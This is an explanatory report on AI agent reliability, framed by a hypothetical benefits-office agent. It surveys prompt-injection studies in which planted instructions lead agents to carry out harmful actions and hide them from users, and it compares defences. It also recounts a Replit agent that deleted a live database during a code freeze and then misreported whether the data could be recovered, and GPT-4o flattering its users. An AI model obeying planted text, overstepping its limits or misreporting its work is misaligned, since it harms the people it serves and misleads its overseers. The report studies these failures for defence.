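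Robustness is also harder to assess when a model writes text, because two differently worded letters can explain the same decision, while an image classifier's labels can simply be checked for a match. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to models that write text by using another classifier to compare the answers. The theory holds if that classifier's error rate stays below a known limit, so part of the difficulty becomes making the classifier accurate enough.

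It is possible that somebody will find a good measure of distance in meaning. But "the same meaning" depends on the task: "about 400 dollars" and "400 dollars" are the same for a chat and different for an eligibility rule. For now, most evidence about language models comes from people who try to break them. (Agents can also change course when someone merely rephrases an instruction, with no attacker involved.)

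### Instructions hidden in documents

The landlord's letter is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. The attack is possible because the vendor's software combines the letter and its own standing instructions into a single text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged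 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. An agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day could still be compromised at an attack success rate of half a percent.

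They also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A vendor that tests its agent only with attacks known to work on weak models will therefore probably overestimate the agent's robustness.

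Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents that work through a computer's command line. They combined 40 realistic tasks with 56 attacks, planted in places such as files and program output, and ran 26,220 trials without defences. A language model judged the attack successful in 19.6% of trials on average. Human review of a sample suggests that this judge tends to miss successful attacks, so the true figure may be higher. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of trials. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out alongside the real work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked trials, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

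Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 1.3% in the competition and 8.4% in the command-line trials. The competition counted every failed draft of an attack as an attempt and usually required concealment, so the two rates measure different things and neither describes the model in general.

A model's robustness also depends on the software around it. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked in their simple test software and replayed them in two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the model, task and attack unchanged. Only 22.4% worked again. This is a distribution shift between test conditions, and it made the agents look more robust, but a shift can also make them look less robust. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical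 interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards).

Those last figures also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time, and at least one of 200 would practically always succeed. Some test cases probably fail after a few attempts while others withstand every attempt, much as the benefits agent's errors cluster on certain pay slips.

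Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition. Claude Opus 5 has since beaten it. The Decoder gives the attack success rate after 15 attempts as 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that is too few to rule out a success rate of 1 or 2%. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

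### Whether capable models become robust by themselves

Robustness might improve on its own as models become more capable. A model that understands a situation better should find it easier to recognize that a landlord's letter is not a legitimate source of instructions about bank accounts. Newer models are harder to fool on Gray Swan's test, which is consistent with this view.

Comparisons within model families are less encouraging. Each row of the table compares a smaller or older model with a larger or newer one (3B means three billion adjustable weights).

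| Source | Models compared | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% → 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B → Gemma 3 27B | 18.7% → 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B → Qwen2.5 32B | 20.9% → 25.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano → GPT-5 | 8.4% → 26.3% |
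| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | 26.3% → 12.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 17.6% → 41.9% |

The rate falls in four rows and rises in three. Across all the models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a hard science test. Models with higher scores tended to be harder to attack, but with so few models the result could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A model's family and how its developer trained it seemed to matter more than its capability.

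An older study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), tests the claim more directly because it includes models without explicit safety training. Among those, larger models were not consistently more robust. Size did help with adversarial training, which adds attacks and the right responses to the training data. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though they needed more computing. In that study, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did, but the trend suggested that very large models with adversarial training might eventually reverse this.

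The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can't settle the question, since Anthropic tests its models for prompt injection and received the competition's attacks on them for its research. The improvement is evidence that capable models can become more robust when developers work on it. The kind of work also matters. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack when the collection mostly repeated the same attack.

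Greater capability might even make models more vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions more diligently may also follow those planted by an attacker, as GPT-5 did. In Nguyen and colleagues' trials, attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps when not under attack. But for any given model, longer runs were no riskier than shorter ones, so the number of steps is probably not the cause.

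### What robustness costs

Randomised smoothing involves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Stronger noise allows a larger certified radius but hides details that the classifier needs. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, raising the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57% and then to 44%. At the highest level they could certify a radius of 3, but only 12% of the images were both correctly classified and certified at that radius.

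For language models, the effect of a defence depends on the defence and the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on a selection of tasks and attacks where agents were especially vulnerable and attacks had an average success rate of 58.2%. Adding explicit instructions to ignore commands in outside content cut this rate to 14.3%, and labelling each piece of outside content with its origin cut it to about 26%. Two separate filter models designed for chat left it at about 44%. Paraphrasing the content lowered the average rate but made two of the five models easier to attack.

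The explicit instructions lowered Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage points, but raised GPT-4o mini's by 8.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42.4. The rates probably rose because the planted instructions no longer distracted the agent from its task. A defence can therefore improve both security and usefulness, and a vendor has to measure both for the model it sells.

A model can also have a low attack rate because it does less work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the 19 models, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut its runs short and left less time for attacks to succeed. Similarly, a benefits agent that passed every claim to a caseworker would resist every hidden instruction, but it wouldn't reduce anyone's workload.

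Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist such attacks is not enough. They call for limiting what an agent can do and preventing untrusted content from influencing which actions it chooses. In the benefits office, the vendor could start by removing the agent's ability to change bank details. The hidden line in the landlord's letter could not then redirect a payment, whichever model the agent used.

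## Reliability of AI products across repeated tasks

Removing the agent's power to change bank details is a product decision, and many such decisions affect how well an agent works from one claim to the next. The benefits office's agent handles about 10,000 claims a month. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a set of test tasks, often after running each task once, but two agents with the same average can serve the office very differently.

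### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has a chance p of completing a task correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. Researchers use two measures for k tries:

chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) = pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in five tries, but it succeeds all five times only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the two figures are 97% and 3%. A programmer who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works cares about the chance of at least one success. An office deciding five people's claims needs every decision to be right, because each claimant gets only one and nobody knows in advance which will be wrong. To get all five right 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of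 99.8% on each.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Suppose the office handles 100 kinds of claim in equal numbers. A steady agent always decides 90 kinds correctly and the other ten incorrectly, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every kind. Both are right 90% of the time, but if each agent decides one claim of each kind five times, the steady agent gets all five runs right for 90 kinds and the erratic agent for about 59.

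The office can test the steady agent to find the ten kinds of case it gets wrong, then send those cases to caseworkers. It cannot do this with the erratic agent. But if nobody does the testing, the steady agent is arguably worse because it fails the same people every time, such as the claimant with the odd pay-slip layout. Someone the erratic agent wrongly refuses would probably succeed on a second try.

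### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a fuller way to describe an agent. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries assess safety-critical systems and found four recurring concerns. They then defined twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question for the benefits office | Measures |
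|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same claim get the same result each time? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
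| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how much harm could that do? | Compliance, severity of violations |

They use "reliability" for all of this, a broader meaning than the engineering definition. They argue that the engineering definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these yet. A benefits agent has a narrower job, so the office could specify all three and count failures as well as using the twelve measures. They deliberately leave attacks and outages out of the framework.

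To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Outcome consistency measures how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, so the score means little without accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of 15 agents completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that completes 71.1% scores 0.71.

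Using only five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck, and its expected score over five runs is 0.2. Using ten runs would halve this error.

An earlier version of the formula was wrong in the other direction, because it gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Before the correction, in *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

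Measuring predictability requires both calibration and discrimination, because an agent's confidence can be right on average without separating correct decisions from incorrect ones. Suppose an agent decides 70% of claims correctly and reports 70% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a caseworker choose which claims to check. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

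The safety score is

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a grave one. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on those three and does grave harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score to 0.85. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint that an agent must meet.

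The safety score still contains an average, so agents with different kinds of violations can get the same score. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a grave violation in 1%. Over 10,000 claims, the first would commit 400 minor violations and the second 100 grave ones, so the office should ask to see the violations as well as the score.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

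Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The study used 165 questions from GAIA, which most people can answer but which take several steps, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. The second benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated airline passenger, looks things up and makes changes such as issuing a refund, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

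Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the testers set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load, so agents may be less consistent at their usual settings. The testers then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. The test software also made tools time out or return errors, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

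The table gives the range of scores on the tracker and the trend that the study reports.

| Measure | Lowest to highest of 15 agents | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | Little improvement |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | Little improvement |
| Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | Little improvement |
| Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | Most models near the maximum |
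| Changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 | Most models near the maximum |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 | Modest improvement |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | Better on tau-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67–0.99 | Clear improvement |

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The pattern held when the team added four newer models in 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the results do not cover models from the second half of 2026.

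Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one.

The high scores for tool faults may overstate how well agents handle them. The test software interfered with 20% of tool calls. Each affected call got up to three retries, with 30%, 50% and 70% chances of success, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults lasted, or about 2% of all calls. In the published pseudocode, the test software makes these retries itself, so the agent had to cope with few of the faults. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes represent only part of what agents meet in practice.

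When instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread instruction on tau-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can lead to a different web search. Benefits claims are closer to tau-bench because the rules are fixed and the tools are few, so the office should have less trouble with rewording.

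All the agents were overconfident on tau-bench. For most of them, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is close to the kind of error a benefits office most needs to avoid.

The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate, so reliability and accuracy rise together. It is hard to tell from the overall score how far reliability lags behind accuracy. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but the scales are not comparable because several of the reliability measures were near their maximum from the start.

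The predictability part also depends on accuracy because it uses the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.59 if it is right half the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, although its ratings are equally uninformative. Some of the small gain in reliability may therefore be accuracy counted twice.

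The most accurate agent on the tracker completes 80.0% of its tasks but scores 0.54 for discrimination, which means its confidence is barely better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

### Whether enough accuracy would settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would not need separate measurement if agents were perfectly accurate, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and can be 100% confident every time. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve, which would keep perfect scores out of reach.

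The last part of the reply is a weak argument when applied to a benefits office, because the claims the office processes do not become harder when somebody publishes a new benchmark. An agent could therefore become nearly perfect at this routine job while still failing many research tasks.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues judge that unattended work with high stakes requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. For 10,000 claims a month, that means between ten errors a month and one every ten months. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, but agents with at most 80% accuracy provide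 little evidence for it.

### The same model in a different product

All these scores measure a model together with the software around it. When Princeton University checked its own test software, it found that a missing component had made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. It also found that agents could get the answers to some questions from a file the software had left accessible or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, which could inflate their scores.

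Tests of election answers raise the same problem. In 2024 about 50 experts tested five models on questions that voters might ask, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers used developer interfaces, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. They wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as chatbot websites, so the result may not reflect what a voter would have seen. The test better matches the situation of the benefits office's vendor, whose agent also uses a developer interface. The vendor can't assume that the safeguards on a chatbot's website also apply to that interface.

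A product can also correct errors that training cannot prevent, because a model cannot have learned about a deadline that a county changed last week. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes connecting ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration deadlines and voting locations with election officials and monitors them for changes.

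More recent tests of election answers show how much results depend on what testers count as a failure. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to 0% between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. But it also gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of queries about elections for governor. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tests six models on whether their answers are clear, complete and up to date. An answer that left out a requirement would fall short of that standard even if everything in it was true, so the same chatbot could score perfectly on one test and poorly on another. The office would have the same difficulty comparing two vendors that each supplied their own error rate.

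A product fault can do more damage when the agent can act. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language instructions. After eight days Lemkin was still broadly positive, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it.

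When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said, among other things, that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause of an error. Replit's response is more informative. The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these changes requires a better model. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it fails to follow an instruction to freeze changes.

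Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weakness before release. Analyzing severity would have revealed irreversible actions such as deletion, and rephrasing the instructions would have shown whether the ban on deleting data still held when worded differently. This is easier to say in hindsight, because testers would first have had to include a realistic live database and a freeze in the test.

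### Assistants and unattended agents

An agent needs to be more reliable when it acts without anyone checking its output first. Programmers can reject the changes a coding assistant suggests, which is partly why such assistants spread widely despite their errors. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it runs unattended. They add that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming assistant that always produces the same ideas is not much use.

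The benefits agent is an assistant as long as a caseworker actually reviews each recommendation. Suppose it gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong. If caseworkers catch 80% of the errors, 200 wrong decisions reach claimants. If they are rushed and catch only 20%, 800 do, and the agent is running almost unattended, although nobody decided that it should.

The office might instead have caseworkers check only the 2,000 claims on which the agent is least confident. Those claims will contain about 200 of the 1,000 errors if the agent's confidence is uninformative, and all 1,000 if it separates right from wrong perfectly. None of the discrimination scores on the tracker is above 0.75, so the office should probably measure how well the agent's confidence identifies errors in the office's own claims before relying on it.

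Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies their measures to finance and gives no overall score, so that a good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad one on another. It recommends setting the minimum results before testing begins and doing more runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. In the benefits office, one minimum might be that 99% of test claims get the correct decision in all five runs, and another that rewording a claim never turns an approval into a refusal. An agent that failed to meet the second minimum could still help caseworkers by listing the documents missing from each claim.

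## Continuity of AI services

An agent that meets both minimums in testing could still fail in use, because its model runs on other companies' computers. A hosted service can fail its customers in three ways even if the model remains just as capable. The service can be unreachable, so that a caseworker who submits a claim gets an error. Its behaviour can change, so that a claim approved on Monday would have been refused on Tuesday. Or the laboratory can withdraw the model, so that the office can no longer use the agent it tested.

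### Downtime in hours

A service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about nine hours at 99.9% and 53 minutes at 99.99%. For an office that opens 40 hours a week, about ten of the 44 hours would fall in opening hours if the downtime were spread evenly across the week, but in the worst case all 44 would, which is more than a full working week.

Outages tend to happen during working hours. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the public incident reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. The OpenAI records start in 2021 and the others in 2023. Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more on weekdays. The table covers five of the eight services in the study.

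| Service | Days between failures, mean (median) | Hours to resolve, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI developer interface | 5.6 (2.0) | 2.6 (1.2) |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 (2.0) | 3.6 (1.3) |
| Anthropic developer interface | 5.2 (2.1) | 2.8 (0.8) |
| Claude chatbot | 4.8 (1.7) | 3.2 (0.9) |
| Character.AI | 8.7 (3.9) | 4.0 (1.0) |

The means are much higher than the medians because companies resolved most incidents within three hours, while 6% to 8% lasted more than a day. Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude. This is true of the medians but not of the means, so the study doesn't clearly show which was more dependable.

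Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Anthropic therefore had about one every two days, lasting 2.8 hours on average, and OpenAI had about one every four days, lasting 5.1 hours on average. If none of these disruptions overlapped, at least one service that developers use was disrupted about 5% of the time at each company.

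The companies' own figures look better. Anthropic (2026) recorded 99.17% availability for its developer interface in the 90 days to 10 June, or about 18 hours of downtime. Anthropic (2026) later recorded 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August, or about 12 hours. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its developer interfaces between December 2025 and March 2026. The periods differ, and OpenAI may have had fewer outages than usual that winter. But Wu's totals for the two companies are so close that some of the gap between their own figures probably comes from how each company counts downtime.

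### What a status page leaves out

Most of these percentages come from status pages, where a company marks each part of its service as working, degraded, or partly or fully out. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, the instructions for a widely used status-page product, explains the arithmetic:

downtime = minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage

Atlassian's status page product does not count slow or degraded service, or planned maintenance, as downtime. Staff have to set the status themselves, and they can edit past downtime. Atlassian also suggests using the page as a sales tool. A rival product from incident.io counts partial outages in full but also treats degraded performance as uptime, according to the company's help page *Status Pages*. On 3 February 2026, some ChatGPT users had trouble loading or starting conversations, in an incident that stayed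 open for more than two hours. OpenAI classed it as degraded performance (*Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations*, 2026), which neither product would count as downtime.

In the study by Chu and colleagues, OpenAI's developer interface had a new incident every 5.6 days, and each took 2.6 hours to resolve, so an incident was open roughly 1.9% of the time. The interface's official downtime, with partial outages weighted at 30%, was 0.18%. Part of the difference is justified, because about 60% of the resolution time was spent checking that a fix had worked, when many users had presumably got their service back. Excluding that time still leaves roughly 0.8%, or about four times the official figure.

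The 30% weight can also cause an error in the other direction. Suppose an outage cuts off one customer in five for ten hours. The status page records three hours of downtime, which is more than the two-hour average across all customers but much less than the ten hours the office lost if it was among those cut off. OpenAI warns that its figures are aggregates and that a customer's own availability may vary with its subscription, model and features. The office should therefore have the vendor log failures of the office's own requests. Relying on a status page during an emergency would also be unwise, because the page itself may be unreachable. On 14 August 2026, a certificate problem kept some people from reaching Anthropic's status page for about three hours.

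### Failures that start at another company

Providers seldom explain their outages. Wu found that 95% of status reports from model developers gave no cause. Where developers did give one for a disruption in the main count, 27% blamed a cloud service they depended on, 20% a new deployment or configuration, and 19% a lack of capacity. Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) likewise found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in its language-model services. (Physical faults in data centres are only part of this.)

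On 18 November 2025, a single bug took down Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for a large share of the internet. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) reports that thousands of other services went down with it. OpenAI (2025) reported a full outage of its websites the same day and attributed it to an unnamed supplier.

A longer failure began on 23 July 2026 when, according to OpenAI (2026), network maintenance at an infrastructure provider went wrong and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. The last services recovered nearly seven hours after the start. OpenAI (2026) reports that two days later an incompatible configuration update interrupted logins and conversations twice within three hours. The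 Next Web (2026) counted that as the company's fourth disruption in four days.

A product can also lose one function while its model keeps working. In November 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 broke the tools Claude uses to read mail and calendars, and many requests failed for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic (2026). An office whose agent looked up claimants' letters in a mailbox could have lost access to them even though the model still worked.

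### Answers that change without warning

Unlike an outage, a drop in the quality of a service's answers may not produce an error message. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

One bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spreads traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A second bug, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could make the system discard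 the most probable next word.

Anthropic's checks missed all this for several reasons. Its tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms and looked random. User reports led the company to investigate in late August. It began releasing a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared, and completed the rollout on its own platforms by 16 September. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

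For the benefits office, the effect of misrouting 0.8% of requests depends on how the misrouted requests are spread across claims. If the agent calls the model five times per claim and each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 4% of claims have at least one bad step. But a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. If all five calls for a claim go to the same server, only 0.8% of claims are affected, but every step in those claims is suspect. The vendor might try to catch such a fault by rerunning 200 old claims each night. If the agent normally gets about ten of them wrong, give or take three, one or two extra errors would pass unnoticed. At the worst rate, 32 of the claims would be misrouted, and the vendor would probably notice.

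On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, among other changes. Each change had looked good alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

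Two days of early usage data and feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company's checks failed to stop the update before release, and none of its tests measured flattery. Standard tests gave good results, and people in a small trial liked the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. It also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It now says it will announce even subtle updates and let concerns about behaviour block a release. In a benefits office, a more agreeable model might go along with a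 caseworker's hunch that a claim is fraudulent. An accuracy test on old claims would not reveal this, because it would not include a caseworker in the conversation.

### Retirement and pinned versions

Model developers commonly let companies pin a model, which means requesting one fixed, dated version instead of the newest. Pinning can protect a customer from the changes a new model brings, but it would not have helped against Anthropic's bugs, because those came from changes to the software that ran the models, not to the models themselves.

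Developers eventually retire pinned versions because keeping each one running ties up chips and staff. The vendor then has to move to a successor, whether or not the office is ready. The office needs enough notice to rerun its test claims and compare the two versions claim by claim. It also needs good records, because if a claimant appeals a refusal after the developer has retired the model, nobody can rerun her claim, and the log of what the agent read and did may be the only evidence left. If a model's weights are published, the vendor can keep its own copy and avoid forced retirement, but it then has to run and secure the model itself.

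Stability also conflicts with security. Suppose a new version obeys 2% of the instructions hidden in documents, where the old one obeyed 5%, but misreads an unusual pay slip and wrongly refuses one claimant in 200 whom the old version would have approved. The office wants to test the new version for two weeks, and will decide 5,000 claims in that time. Keeping the old version during the test avoids 25 wrongful refusals. If ten letters with hidden instructions arrive in those two weeks, the delay allows an expected 0.3 extra hijacked claims (10 × 3%). If a template containing hidden instructions spreads and 1,000 such letters arrive, the delay allows 30.

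No fixed waiting period suits both situations. It is better for the vendor to make urgent fixes outside the model where it can, for example by blocking a tool or sending all landlords' letters to caseworkers, and to test the new model in the meantime. This slows some claims but leaves the agent's other decisions unchanged.

### What the contracts promise

Many customers have no promise of availability. *The Provider Reliability Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026), a post on a personal engineering blog, reported in April that neither Anthropic's standard service nor OpenAI's direct developer interface came with one. Google's Vertex AI published a target of 99.5%, and Microsoft offered 99.9% for OpenAI's models on its own cloud. A vendor that promises the office 99.9% availability can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If its only model supplier delivers 99.46%, the vendor's service will be down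 for nearly four hours.

When a supplier breaks a promise, the usual remedy is a credit against the bill. Atlassian's terms for its enterprise cloud software give back 5% of the monthly fee when availability falls below 99.95%, 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%. A seven-hour outage reduces availability over a 30-day month to 99.03%. On similar terms, an office paying 4,000 dollars a month would get a 400-dollar credit for a day on which about 500 claims were held up, and the claimants would get nothing.

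Contracts of this kind commonly exclude planned maintenance and events outside the supplier's control, which could include a failure at the supplier's own supplier. They also tend to measure whether a service responds, not how good the response is. Anthropic's misrouted requests all went to working servers, so the service could have met a 99.9% availability promise throughout August. The office would do better to negotiate for protections that credits do not provide, such as notice of changes, a minimum lifetime for each model version, and the right to leave with its data.

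### Fallbacks worth rehearsing

The right fallback depends on how long the outage lasts. If it lasts a few minutes, the software can save the claim and try again. tianpan.co (2026) lists stored answers among the options. These would suit general questions about opening hours but not decisions on individual claims.

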